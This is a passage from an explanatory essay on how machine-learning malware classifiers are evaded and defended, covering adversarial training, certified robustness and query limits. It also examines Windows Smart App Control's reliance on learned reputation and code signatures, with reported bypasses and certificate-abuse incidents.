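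In 2020 the organisers of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition let defenders submit their own models. The winner, PEberus, combined several different classifiers with a check for suspicious series of queries, and according to *Against All Odds* (2020) it resisted a variety of attacks from independent teams. However, CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that two attackers, both from the 2019 Oliveira team, bypassed all three models in that year's contest, including PEberus. They had also entered their own defence, and CUJO AI noted that building one helps an entrant attack the others.

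These contests favour the attacker, who needs only one working version of each file and faces no other layers of protection. But their advantage over most research papers is that the people attacking a defence had no stake in its success.

### Training on the attacker's variants

Adversarial training keeps the benign evidence and tries to make it harder to exploit. The defender attacks the model during training, labels the evasive files correctly as malicious and trains on them. In symbols, the defender looks for the model settings θ that achieve

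min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L( s_θ(φ(x′)), y ) ].

Here y is the correct label of file x, and the loss L grows as the score gets further from y. The inner part simulates the attacker by finding the version of x that the model gets most wrong. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that worst error. Δ(x) is the set of versions the defender knows how to make, and it is always smaller than T(x), the set of all versions that would work.

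Suppose this shrinks each negative weight in the toy model from −0.5 to −0.3. Malware with eight benign-looking additions now totals 3.8 − (8 × 0.3) = 1.4, and the model flags it. The installer totals −1 + 1.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and still passes, so the defender avoids the false alarm that the monotonic model raised. But the attacker can still evade the model by making more additions, since thirteen bring the malware's total down to −0.1.

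The most thorough recent test used REPLICANT, the Android attack described earlier. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven classifiers over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attack agent with full access to the current classifier's scores, then retrained the classifier on the evasive apps the agent had produced during its training. After the last round, a newly trained REPLICANT agent evaded the classifiers 9.9% of the time on average, and the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which had not been used in the training, evaded them 16.3% of the time.

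The choice of training attack mattered a great deal. When the researchers hardened the same classifiers with the older attack instead, that attack evaded them 35.6% of the time on average, and REPLICANT 62.4%. The older attack evaded one of them, a random forest, only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 77.4% of the time. The older attack always picks the most effective addition, so it keeps producing similar files, whereas REPLICANT's agents try many options while they learn. A vendor that tests a hardened model only with the attack used to harden it will overestimate the protection.

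Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years without updates, the hardened classifiers did slightly better than the originals, 29.5 against 26.7, perhaps because the disguised apps resembled some of the variation that appeared later. The average loss in ordinary detection is therefore moderate and may fade, although some classifiers had large early losses, including a linear one that dropped from 78.7 to 60.8.

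The protection from hardening depends heavily on what the attacker can change. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the available code fragments. Against an attacker limited to the same half, the evasion rate was 8.7%, but REPLICANT's rate rose to 91.3% as they gave the attacker the rest in stages. The new fragments were of the same general kind as the old ones, so the attacker needed no new technique. Benign apps supply more code all the time, and a defender can't collect all of it in advance.

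### DeepTrust in the 2025 competition

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) combines adversarial training with an arrangement that makes the score harder for an attacker to follow. It uses two neural networks of the same design, one trained against strong attacks and the other against weaker ones. If the more robust network gives an app a score of at least 0.78, the app counts as malicious. Otherwise, the system may use the score from the second network, which raises fewer false alarms. If it doesn't, it keeps the first network's score. The attacker sees a single score without knowing which network it came from, so a change that lowers one network's score may have no visible effect.

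The system won the main track of an Android malware competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers used the detectors' scores to guide changes to the feature vectors of 1,250 malicious apps, and accepted only detectors that flagged at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps. Sec-SVM is a linear classifier that spreads its weights over many features to resist evasion.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detected, unmodified | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed |
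|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

DeepTrust did far better than the other entries, but it still missed four in five malicious apps once attackers changed 100 of the nearly 1.5 million features. On a million benign apps, it would also raise about 9,800 false alarms, almost three times DREBIN's 3,600, and many products need fewer than 1,000.

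These attacks changed feature vectors directly, and some of the altered vectors may not correspond to any working app. The organisers' other attack modified real apps, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues found that DeepTrust detected 77.7% of them, almost as many as without an attack. But that attacker knew neither the model nor its features, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the results comes from having to build a working app. Neither attack was designed specifically against DeepTrust. An attacker who knew how its two networks take turns might do better, as Biggio's team did once they adapted their attack to neural networks that had seemed robust.

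### Certificates for small changes

The goal of certified robustness is to prove that no change up to a certain size will alter a classifier's verdict, whatever the attacker knows, whereas experiments can show only that particular attacks failed.

Randomised smoothing is the usual method, and one version works by deletion. The defender makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy at random with probability p, and has an ordinary classifier judge what remains. The majority decides. Suppose that a share q of the copies of some malware come out as malicious, and that the attacker then overwrites r bytes. A copy loses all r of those bytes with probability pʳ. The attacker's change has vanished from such a copy, so the classifier gives the same answer as for the original. The change can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes, and the verdict is certain to remain malicious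 if

q − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

With 99% of the votes malicious, this condition allows the following numbers of changed bytes:

| Share of bytes deleted | Largest certified change |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 22 bytes |
| 99.5% | 134 bytes |

Deleting more bytes strengthens the certificate but leaves the classifier less of the file to judge from. At 99.5% deletion, each copy of a 1 MB program keeps only about 5,000 bytes, scattered through the file. A vote among 1,000 copies also requires running the classifier 1,000 times per file. If the classifier is wrong about the original malware, smoothing makes that verdict stable rather than correcting it.

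Some attacks fall within such limits, including one that fooled Gmail's file-type model by changing at most 13 bytes. But AVHunter's attack on antivirus products altered about 3% of each file. In a 1 MB program that is 30,000 bytes, more than 200 times the largest certificate in the table. GAMMA's additions were several times the size of the original file. A certificate measures how many bytes differ, which has very little to do with whether two programs do the same thing. Compressing a program, for example, can change nearly every byte without changing its behaviour.

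Researchers are trying to extend the certificates in several ways. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary from one input to another. Its guarantee depends on the longest series of bytes that the original and altered files share in the same order, so it covers inserted and deleted bytes as well as overwritten ones. A 2023 approach runs MalConv on one stretch of a file at a time and takes a vote, so a change confined to one place can affect only a few votes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) reviews this work and applies the method to features instead of bytes, removing groups of features at random and adding noise to others. This is closer to how an attacker works, because one piece of added code may change thousands of bytes but only a few features. The guarantee still covers only changes up to a certain size, and an attacker who can keep adding code doesn't have to stay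 within that limit.

A monotonic model is certified against additions of any size, but not against removals. If attackers disguise malware by padding it, this guarantee is far more useful than one that covers only 134 bytes.

### Hiding the model and limiting queries

A vendor can make its model harder to study without changing it. It can keep the model on its own servers, return a verdict without a score, limit how many files a customer may submit, and watch for anyone who submits a long series of nearly identical files. Researchers call the last measure a stateful defence because the product has to remember earlier queries.

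These measures would obstruct many of the attacks described so far. One of Rigaki and Garcia's attacks needed about 210 queries per file, and Lowd and Meek's spammer typically sent thousands of test messages.

The REPLICANT attack received only verdicts from the target and made at most 20 queries per malicious app, yet it evaded the target 78.8% of the time, using 7.4 queries per app on average. These averages include tests with practice models quite unlike the target. When the practice model had the same design and features as the target but different training data, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time and needed an average of 3.6 queries. A query limit would therefore have to be below ten per app to hinder such an attack, and a legitimate software company may scan more versions of one program than that in a day.

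Limiting attackers to one submission would still let some evasive apps through. McFadden and colleagues also took apps that had evaded the practice model and submitted them to the target without further changes. On average, 43.3% passed, but the figure varied with the target. For the hardest target, with a practice model that differed from it in every respect, only 4.2% passed, compared with 41.1% when the attacker could submit up to 20 versions. For a model that unusual, query limits would prevent most of the successful attacks.

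Watching for suspicious series of queries has similar limits. PEberus did this and still lost to one team. McFadden and colleagues mention published attacks that try to keep the number of detected queries low, and an attacker can also spread submissions over several accounts. Developers who scan each new build of their own software presumably look much like an attacker testing variants, so a strict rule would flag them too. Monitoring doesn't help when the product runs offline on the attacker's own machine, because the vendor never sees the queries.

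Hiding the model affects only how long an attacker takes to find a way past it. The weakness remains because whether a file evades detection doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. In the toy model, malware with eight benign-looking additions totals −0.2 whether the attacker calculated the eight from the weights or found them by luck.

Delaying the attacker still helps somewhat, because it gives the vendor more time to notice the attacker or update the model. Customers lose almost nothing when they get a verdict without a score, so vendors have little reason to reveal scores.

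### Retraining on what gets caught

Vendors retrain their models regularly, and malware that fooled the last version can go into the training data for the next. In the toy model, suppose analysts find the padded malware and the vendor retrains. The eight features the attacker added now appear in malicious files as well as benign ones, so their weights move towards zero and the padded malware's score returns to about 3.8. The attacker then looks for eight other features still weighted −0.5.

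Retraining on ordinary new malware helps even less. McFadden and colleagues updated their classifiers every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the classifiers were unsure of them. Average F1 over three years rose from 26.7 to 49.8, but a REPLICANT agent with full access still evaded the classifiers 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9%. When the researchers updated hardened classifiers in the same way, the evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly disguised apps to each update kept it at 0.6%, with almost no loss in F1.

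That 0.6% is a best case, because the agent had finished learning before the updates began and never adjusted to them. Herzog and colleagues tested an attacker who does adjust. Every month, the attacker disguised all new malware with full knowledge of the current model, and the disguised apps could then enter the next update. Over 30 months:

| Ordinary (non-monotonic) model | Evasion rate | F1 without attacks | F1 under attack |
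|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Boosted decision trees | 80.7% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Small neural network | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| The researchers' design, any feature | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |

All five models had evasion rates of at least 96% when the disguised apps stayed out of retraining, so including those apps helped some models a lot but didn't help DREBIN. Monthly updates never fully blocked the attacker from evading any of these models, because the attacker made a new version each month to evade the latest update. A real attacker would rarely have a complete copy of every new model and might take longer.

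Retraining also depends on someone noticing the malware. In these experiments, an analyst labelled only the apps that the model was least sure about, so malware that the model confidently judged benign never reached the analyst. A drift detector may flag some of it, but the rest stays out of the training data or, worse, enters it labelled benign.

A malware classifier becomes easier to evade each year that its vendor doesn't retrain it. The REPLICANT attack, which had access only to classifiers' verdicts and was limited to 20 queries, succeeded with 78.7% of malware from the year after their training data ended and 95.4% of malware from three years after.

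## What follows for letting a classifier decide which software is trusted?

The harm from an evasion attack depends on what a benign verdict allows. Suppose a company requires its IT staff to review every new program before it runs, and adds a malware classifier to save time. If the classifier only raises alarms, staff review the flagged programs first and still check the rest, including any malware that evaded the classifier. If a benign verdict instead counts as permission to run, the same malware runs immediately, without review.

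Most home users have ordinary antivirus software, which lets a program run unless some part of it flags the program. If the classifier misses a malicious file, these users are roughly where they would have been without the classifier, though they may take more risks if they think the software has cleared the file.

### How adapted malware changes a pool of approved programs

Take 1,000 new programs, of which 10 are malicious, and a classifier that detects 99% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented. On average, the classifier passes 0.1 malicious programs and blocks about one of the 990 benign ones. If m is the malicious share before the check, e the share of malware that passes and f the false positive rate, the malicious share of the approved programs is

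m·e / ( m·e + (1 − m)(1 − f) ).

With m = 0.01, e = 0.01 and f = 0.001, this comes to about 0.01%, or one program in 10,000.

If attackers then adapt and 80% of their files evade the classifier, about 8 malicious programs pass, and the malicious share of the approved programs rises to about 0.8%. The share was 1% before any check, so approval now provides almost no evidence that a program is safe. The classifier hasn't changed, and it still classifies about 99% of the 1,000 programs correctly.

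The company might not notice, because the number of false alarms would stay the same and a drop from ten true alarms to about two could look like a quiet month.

An evasion rate of 80% is pessimistic for malware in general, because most malware has probably not been modified to evade a classifier. The rate is close to AVHunter's average against antivirus products, although that test favoured the attacker. An attacker who knows which classifier decides what software a particular company trusts also has a strong reason to modify files to evade it.

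### Why the miss rates of several layers don't simply multiply

The company could add more checks. If each of three checks misses 10% of malware, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct only if the checks fail independently. In general, the chance that a malicious file gets past checks A, B and C is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

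where P(B | A) is the chance that a file gets past B when it has already got past A. If one change to the file defeats all three checks, both conditional chances are close to 1, and the second and third checks add almost nothing. If 80% of malicious files carry such a change, the three checks together miss 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.001), or just over 80%.

In the real case of Zombie ZIP, one false header at first got malware past nearly all common antivirus products. Someone who multiplied the products' usual miss rates would have concluded that this was practically impossible.

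Another check helps if it depends on something the attacker's change doesn't affect. Padding a malicious file with benign-looking content doesn't change what the program does when it runs, so a product that monitors behaviour can still catch it. A second static model trained on similar data is less useful, because a file that evades one such model often evades another.

### How Windows decides what may run

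Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, makes a learned prediction part of the permission to run. In Microsoft's *Smart App Control*, the company describes it as using AI to let a process run only if it is "predicted to be safe", with information that Microsoft updates daily. The decision has three steps, according to Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions*:

1. A Microsoft cloud service predicts whether the program is safe, using what it has learned from the huge number of programs it sees every day. A confident prediction settles the matter either way.
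2. If the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows checks whether the program has a valid digital signature. If it does, the program runs.
3. If it doesn't, Windows treats the program as untrusted and blocks it.

A digital signature, unlike the byte-pattern signatures in antivirus products, identifies a file's publisher and shows whether the file has changed since the publisher signed it.

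Public descriptions of the order differ slightly. *Smart App Control*, a post on text/plain, the personal blog of someone who works on Microsoft Defender, mentions the cloud lookup only for unsigned files, so it is unclear whether every signed program also gets a prediction.

Smart App Control is a form of default-deny, because it blocks any program that has neither a valid signature nor a confident prediction that it is safe. This makes it stricter than an ordinary antivirus product, which lets unsigned malware through if it scores below the threshold. Smart App Control also checks the libraries and scripts that a program loads. SmartScreen, an older Windows feature, checks only the main program file, and only if it came from an untrusted source such as the internet.

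However, the prediction and the signature are alternative ways to gain approval, so an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose that 5% of malware gets a confident "safe" prediction, the service is unsure about the rest, and 10% of that remainder has a valid signature. The share that runs is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 14.5%.

If Windows required both a favorable prediction and a signature, and malware's chances of passing the two checks were independent, only 0.5% of malware would run. But Windows would also block every legitimate program that is unsigned or too new for a confident prediction, and few users would tolerate that.

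Turning on Smart App Control also puts Defender into a "Hybrid" mode, according to text/plain, in which it scans fewer files and monitors the behaviour of fewer processes, unless a process seems particularly interesting. This is presumably for speed, since programs that have already passed a strict check need less monitoring. But malware that was wrongly approved may face less monitoring than it would with Smart App Control off.

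### Borrowed and planted reputation

Smart App Control's cloud service is a reputation system, so it rates a program by its history, prevalence and signer as well as its content. The security company Elastic tested how attackers could exploit such ratings. Its *Dismantling Smart App Control*, published in August 2024, describes several weaknesses besides malware with a valid signature.

Malware can exploit another program's good reputation. Some trusted programs are designed to run instructions from other files, and a good rating for the program doesn't show whether those instructions are safe. Elastic found many such programs and used one to get past Smart App Control without triggering a warning. The program itself was harmless, so its rating was correct, and a more accurate classifier would have made no difference unless it also examined the instructions.

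An attacker can also plant a program that seems harmless and let it build a reputation. The program contains something the attacker can use later, such as a known flaw or code that stays inactive until a certain date. Elastic ran a file of this kind on one machine, and Smart App Control rated it good after about two hours. SmartScreen appeared to require a program to be much more widespread before trusting it.

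Planting a reputation resembles data poisoning because the attacker changes the information the service relies on, but the attacker doesn't need to wait for the service to retrain a model. The service could make planting slower and more expensive by requiring a longer history or more users. That would also delay approval for legitimate programs from small developers, who have few users.

The remaining weakness most resembles an ordinary evasion attack. Many reputation systems identify a file by its hash, which changes if even one byte does, so an altered file should lose its good rating. Elastic found that it could change certain parts of a trusted program, including some of its code, and keep the rating. The altered file ran even though Microsoft could never have seen it. Elastic suggested that the service might compare files by similarity or use a learned model that approves files very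 similar to known good ones. Outsiders can't inspect the service, so this is a guess, but it fits the result.

These tests show that the weaknesses existed, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. The two-hour figure, for instance, comes from a single sample. Elastic also sells competing security software, and it ends its article by recommending that customers not rely only on the protection built into Windows. But it released demonstrations that others could check, and it called reputation systems "a powerful layer for blocking commodity malware", meaning mass-produced malware.

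### What Microsoft has changed since

Elastic also reported that a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files let attackers remove the label that marks a download as coming from the internet. It found samples on VirusTotal that exploited the flaw, the oldest more than six years old. Microsoft patched the flaw in September 2024 (Kolsek, 2024, *Micropatches for "LNK Stomping" Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass*).

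Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix for the weaknesses in the ratings themselves. It can change its cloud service without telling anyone, so the results from 2024 may be out of date, but nobody seems to have published a retest.

The main changes in 2026 concerned the on/off switch for Smart App Control. Until then, a user who turned the feature off had to reinstall Windows to get it back. According to Neowin's *This Windows 11 feature no longer requires clean-installing the system*, this was because a computer that had run without the protection could no longer be considered safe.

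In January 2026, Smart App Control wrongly began blocking parts of the software that ASUS supplies to control the hardware of its ROG Xbox Ally, a handheld games console it developed with Microsoft. Owners had trouble adjusting performance and starting some games. They could wait for a fix or turn off Smart App Control, which they could not turn back on without reinstalling Windows. Price (2026) suggests in *Windows security breaks ROG Xbox Ally handheld game consoles* that either ASUS had not set up its certificates properly or Microsoft's records were out of date.

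Microsoft had planned to make the switch reversible that same month but postponed the change, according to Windows Report's *Smart App Control Still Requires Clean Windows 11 Install After Microsoft Reversal*. Microsoft began rolling the change out in April. An update on 13 October then disabled the switch on some computers where the feature was off, but didn't affect computers where it was on. Clubic's *Microsoft corrige un bug particulièrement malvenu pour la sécurité de votre PC* reports that an optional update on 28 October fixed this for the two newest versions of Windows 11.

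A reversible switch makes a wrong block less harmful, because a user can turn the feature off, run the program and turn the feature back on. But Windows will presumably block the same program the next time it loads. Malware that runs while the feature is off could also alter the system in ways that last after the feature is back on, so the original worry remains.

### Relying on the publisher's signature

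Windows could ignore the classifier's prediction and trust only programs with valid digital signatures. Changing a signed file to fool a classifier would normally invalidate the signature, so the methods in earlier sections would not help an attacker. But a signature doesn't establish that a program is safe. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues the certificate used for signing, so an attacker can succeed by deceiving the authority or stealing a certificate.

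Criminals can also pay to have their malware signed. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Fox Tempest, which signed malware for other criminals, including ransomware gangs. The group used Microsoft's own signing service to create more than a thousand certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. The service cost between $5,000 and $9,000, and the signed malware posed as programs such as Microsoft Teams, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft thus issued signatures that made malware more likely to run on its own operating system. It has revoked the certificates and disrupted the group's operation, but *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the group kept adapting and tried to move elsewhere.

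In April 2026, attackers sent malware disguised as a customer's screenshot through a support chat at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and gained control of two employees' machines. They used this access to obtain certificates that DigiCert had approved for customers but not yet delivered. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) reports that the security company Expel attributed the theft to part of a Chinese cybercrime group, which used the certificates to sign its own malware. These were "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter proof of identity than ordinary ones.

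Signatures have one advantage over a classifier's verdict, because the issuer can revoke a certificate and so withdraw trust from everything signed with it. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, each within 24 hours of discovering the problem, and tied 27 of them to the attackers. But someone has to discover the problem before the issuer can act. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that one of the two machines stayed compromised for almost two weeks because its security software wasn't working properly, and that DigiCert learned of 11 of the 27 certificates from outsiders' reports.

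The same article describes the opposite error, in which Microsoft Defender mistook DigiCert's root certificates for malware and removed them from some Windows machines. Windows uses root certificates to check other certificates, so removing one can make legitimate signed programs look untrustworthy. Signature checks and malware detection are therefore less independent than they seem.

### Approving each program in advance

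A stricter form of default-deny uses a list of approved programs instead of a model's predictions. An attacker can't get new malware onto the list by lowering a model's score, and has to exploit a program already on the list or deceive the person who maintains the list. Elastic compares borrowed reputation to earlier attacks on such lists, in which the attacker misused programs that the organisation had good reason to trust.

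The main drawback is the labour. If someone spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,000 new programs in the earlier example, the reviews would take 250 hours and delay 990 harmless programs. This may be acceptable for a machine that runs the same few programs for years, but it is much harder for software developers, who constantly produce new, unsigned programs. Smart App Control has the same difficulty, even though much of its approval is automatic. According to text/plain, it is too disruptive on many developers' and companies' machines, so Windows first observes how a computer is used and turns the feature on only if the computer seems suitable.

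Blocking can also break software that people depend on, even when the reason for it is sound. In April 2026, Microsoft added drivers with known security flaws to the list that Windows blocks. Drivers are programs that work closely with the core of Windows. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) warns that backup programs relying on these drivers might fail and that users should install newer versions. A company that installed the update without noticing the warning could have lost its backups.

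### Limiting what a program can do

Running a program in an isolated environment, where it can do little damage, makes the classifier's verdict less important. In *When machine learning is hacked*, Mello's article on the lessons of the Cylance bypass, Gregory Webb argues that security should rely less on predicting which files are malicious. He says malware can't do harm if it runs in isolation, so a company no longer needs to worry whether the code is good or bad. Webb was the chief executive of Bromium, which sold isolation software, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

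The argument works better for a program that needs very little access, such as one that displays a downloaded document, than for a backup program, which has to read the user's files. If the backup program is really ransomware, that access is enough for it to cause the harm. Somebody still has to decide how much access each program gets, which depends on whether they trust it. Isolation also fails if the software that enforces it has a flaw, although attackers then have to find the flaw as well as get their program to run.

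### Asking a person

People can consider information that a classifier doesn't have, such as who sent a file and why, but attackers can deceive people too. The Hacker News' *ValleyRAT Backdoor Hides in Signed Adware That Users Add to Antivirus Exclusions* (2026) describes malware that hid in a signed wallpaper program. Users had set their antivirus products to ignore the program, and the malware then disabled Windows Defender. The users presumably thought the antivirus warnings were false alarms about an annoying but harmless program.

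Ordinary users are poorly placed to decide whether to trust a program, because they usually already want to run it. A trained analyst should do better but costs far more. Both must decide repeatedly, and frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings. In the DigiCert case, people helped the attackers by opening their file, but outside researchers also found many of the misused certificates. That suggests using people to investigate a few suspicious cases rather than to approve every program.

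### How much authority should the verdict have?

Vendors have a good case that learned models are worth using. In its reply to the 2019 bypass, quoted by Mello, Cylance called machine learning "the most effective tool in combating malware" and said that models are meant to evolve through retraining. Microsoft emphasises that its service can rate programs it has never seen. The EMBER2024 results support the claim about new malware. The claim about retraining is weaker, because monthly updates in the Android experiments didn't stop attackers who adapted to each new model.

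Other specialists in Mello's article supported machine learning but wanted to combine it with older methods. Hyrum Anderson, lead author of the 2018 reinforcement learning study and then chief scientist of the security company Endgame, pointed out that byte-pattern signatures detect known malware almost perfectly and with almost no false alarms. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at 451 Research, thought anyone relying on a single model might have a problem and recommended several layers, including several layers of machine learning. Using several models helps only if they don't share the same weaknesses.

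The CERT Coordination Center was more pessimistic about the models. It expected machine learning to remain open to manipulation and told developers to keep signatures and rules alongside it. It also advised companies to check downloads somewhere other than on the user's machine, for example in the email server or the web proxy that connects the company to the internet. This second check is useful if it works differently, or if the attacker can't test files against it in private. If the email server runs the same model as the user's machine, a file that evades one will evade the other.

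ESET advised against letting a single language model make the decision, and the same reason applies to any malware classifier that an attacker can deliberately cause to return a benign verdict.

All of these positions allow the two verdicts to be treated differently. In the example with 1,000 programs, about 91% of the flagged programs are malicious before attackers adapt, and about 67% afterwards. Since only 1% of all the programs are malicious, a malicious verdict is still a good reason to block or examine a program. The benign verdict loses nearly all its value because attackers work to obtain it. A company can reasonably let a classifier block programs on its own while requiring other evidence before allowing a program to run.

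Smart App Control follows this principle only in part. When the cloud service can't make a confident prediction, Windows requires a signature rather than treating the program as approved. But an unsigned program can run on the strength of a confident prediction of safety alone. Microsoft could keep Defender's full monitoring on for programs approved only in this way. The computer would run somewhat slower, but malware that evaded the classifier would still have its behavior checked.
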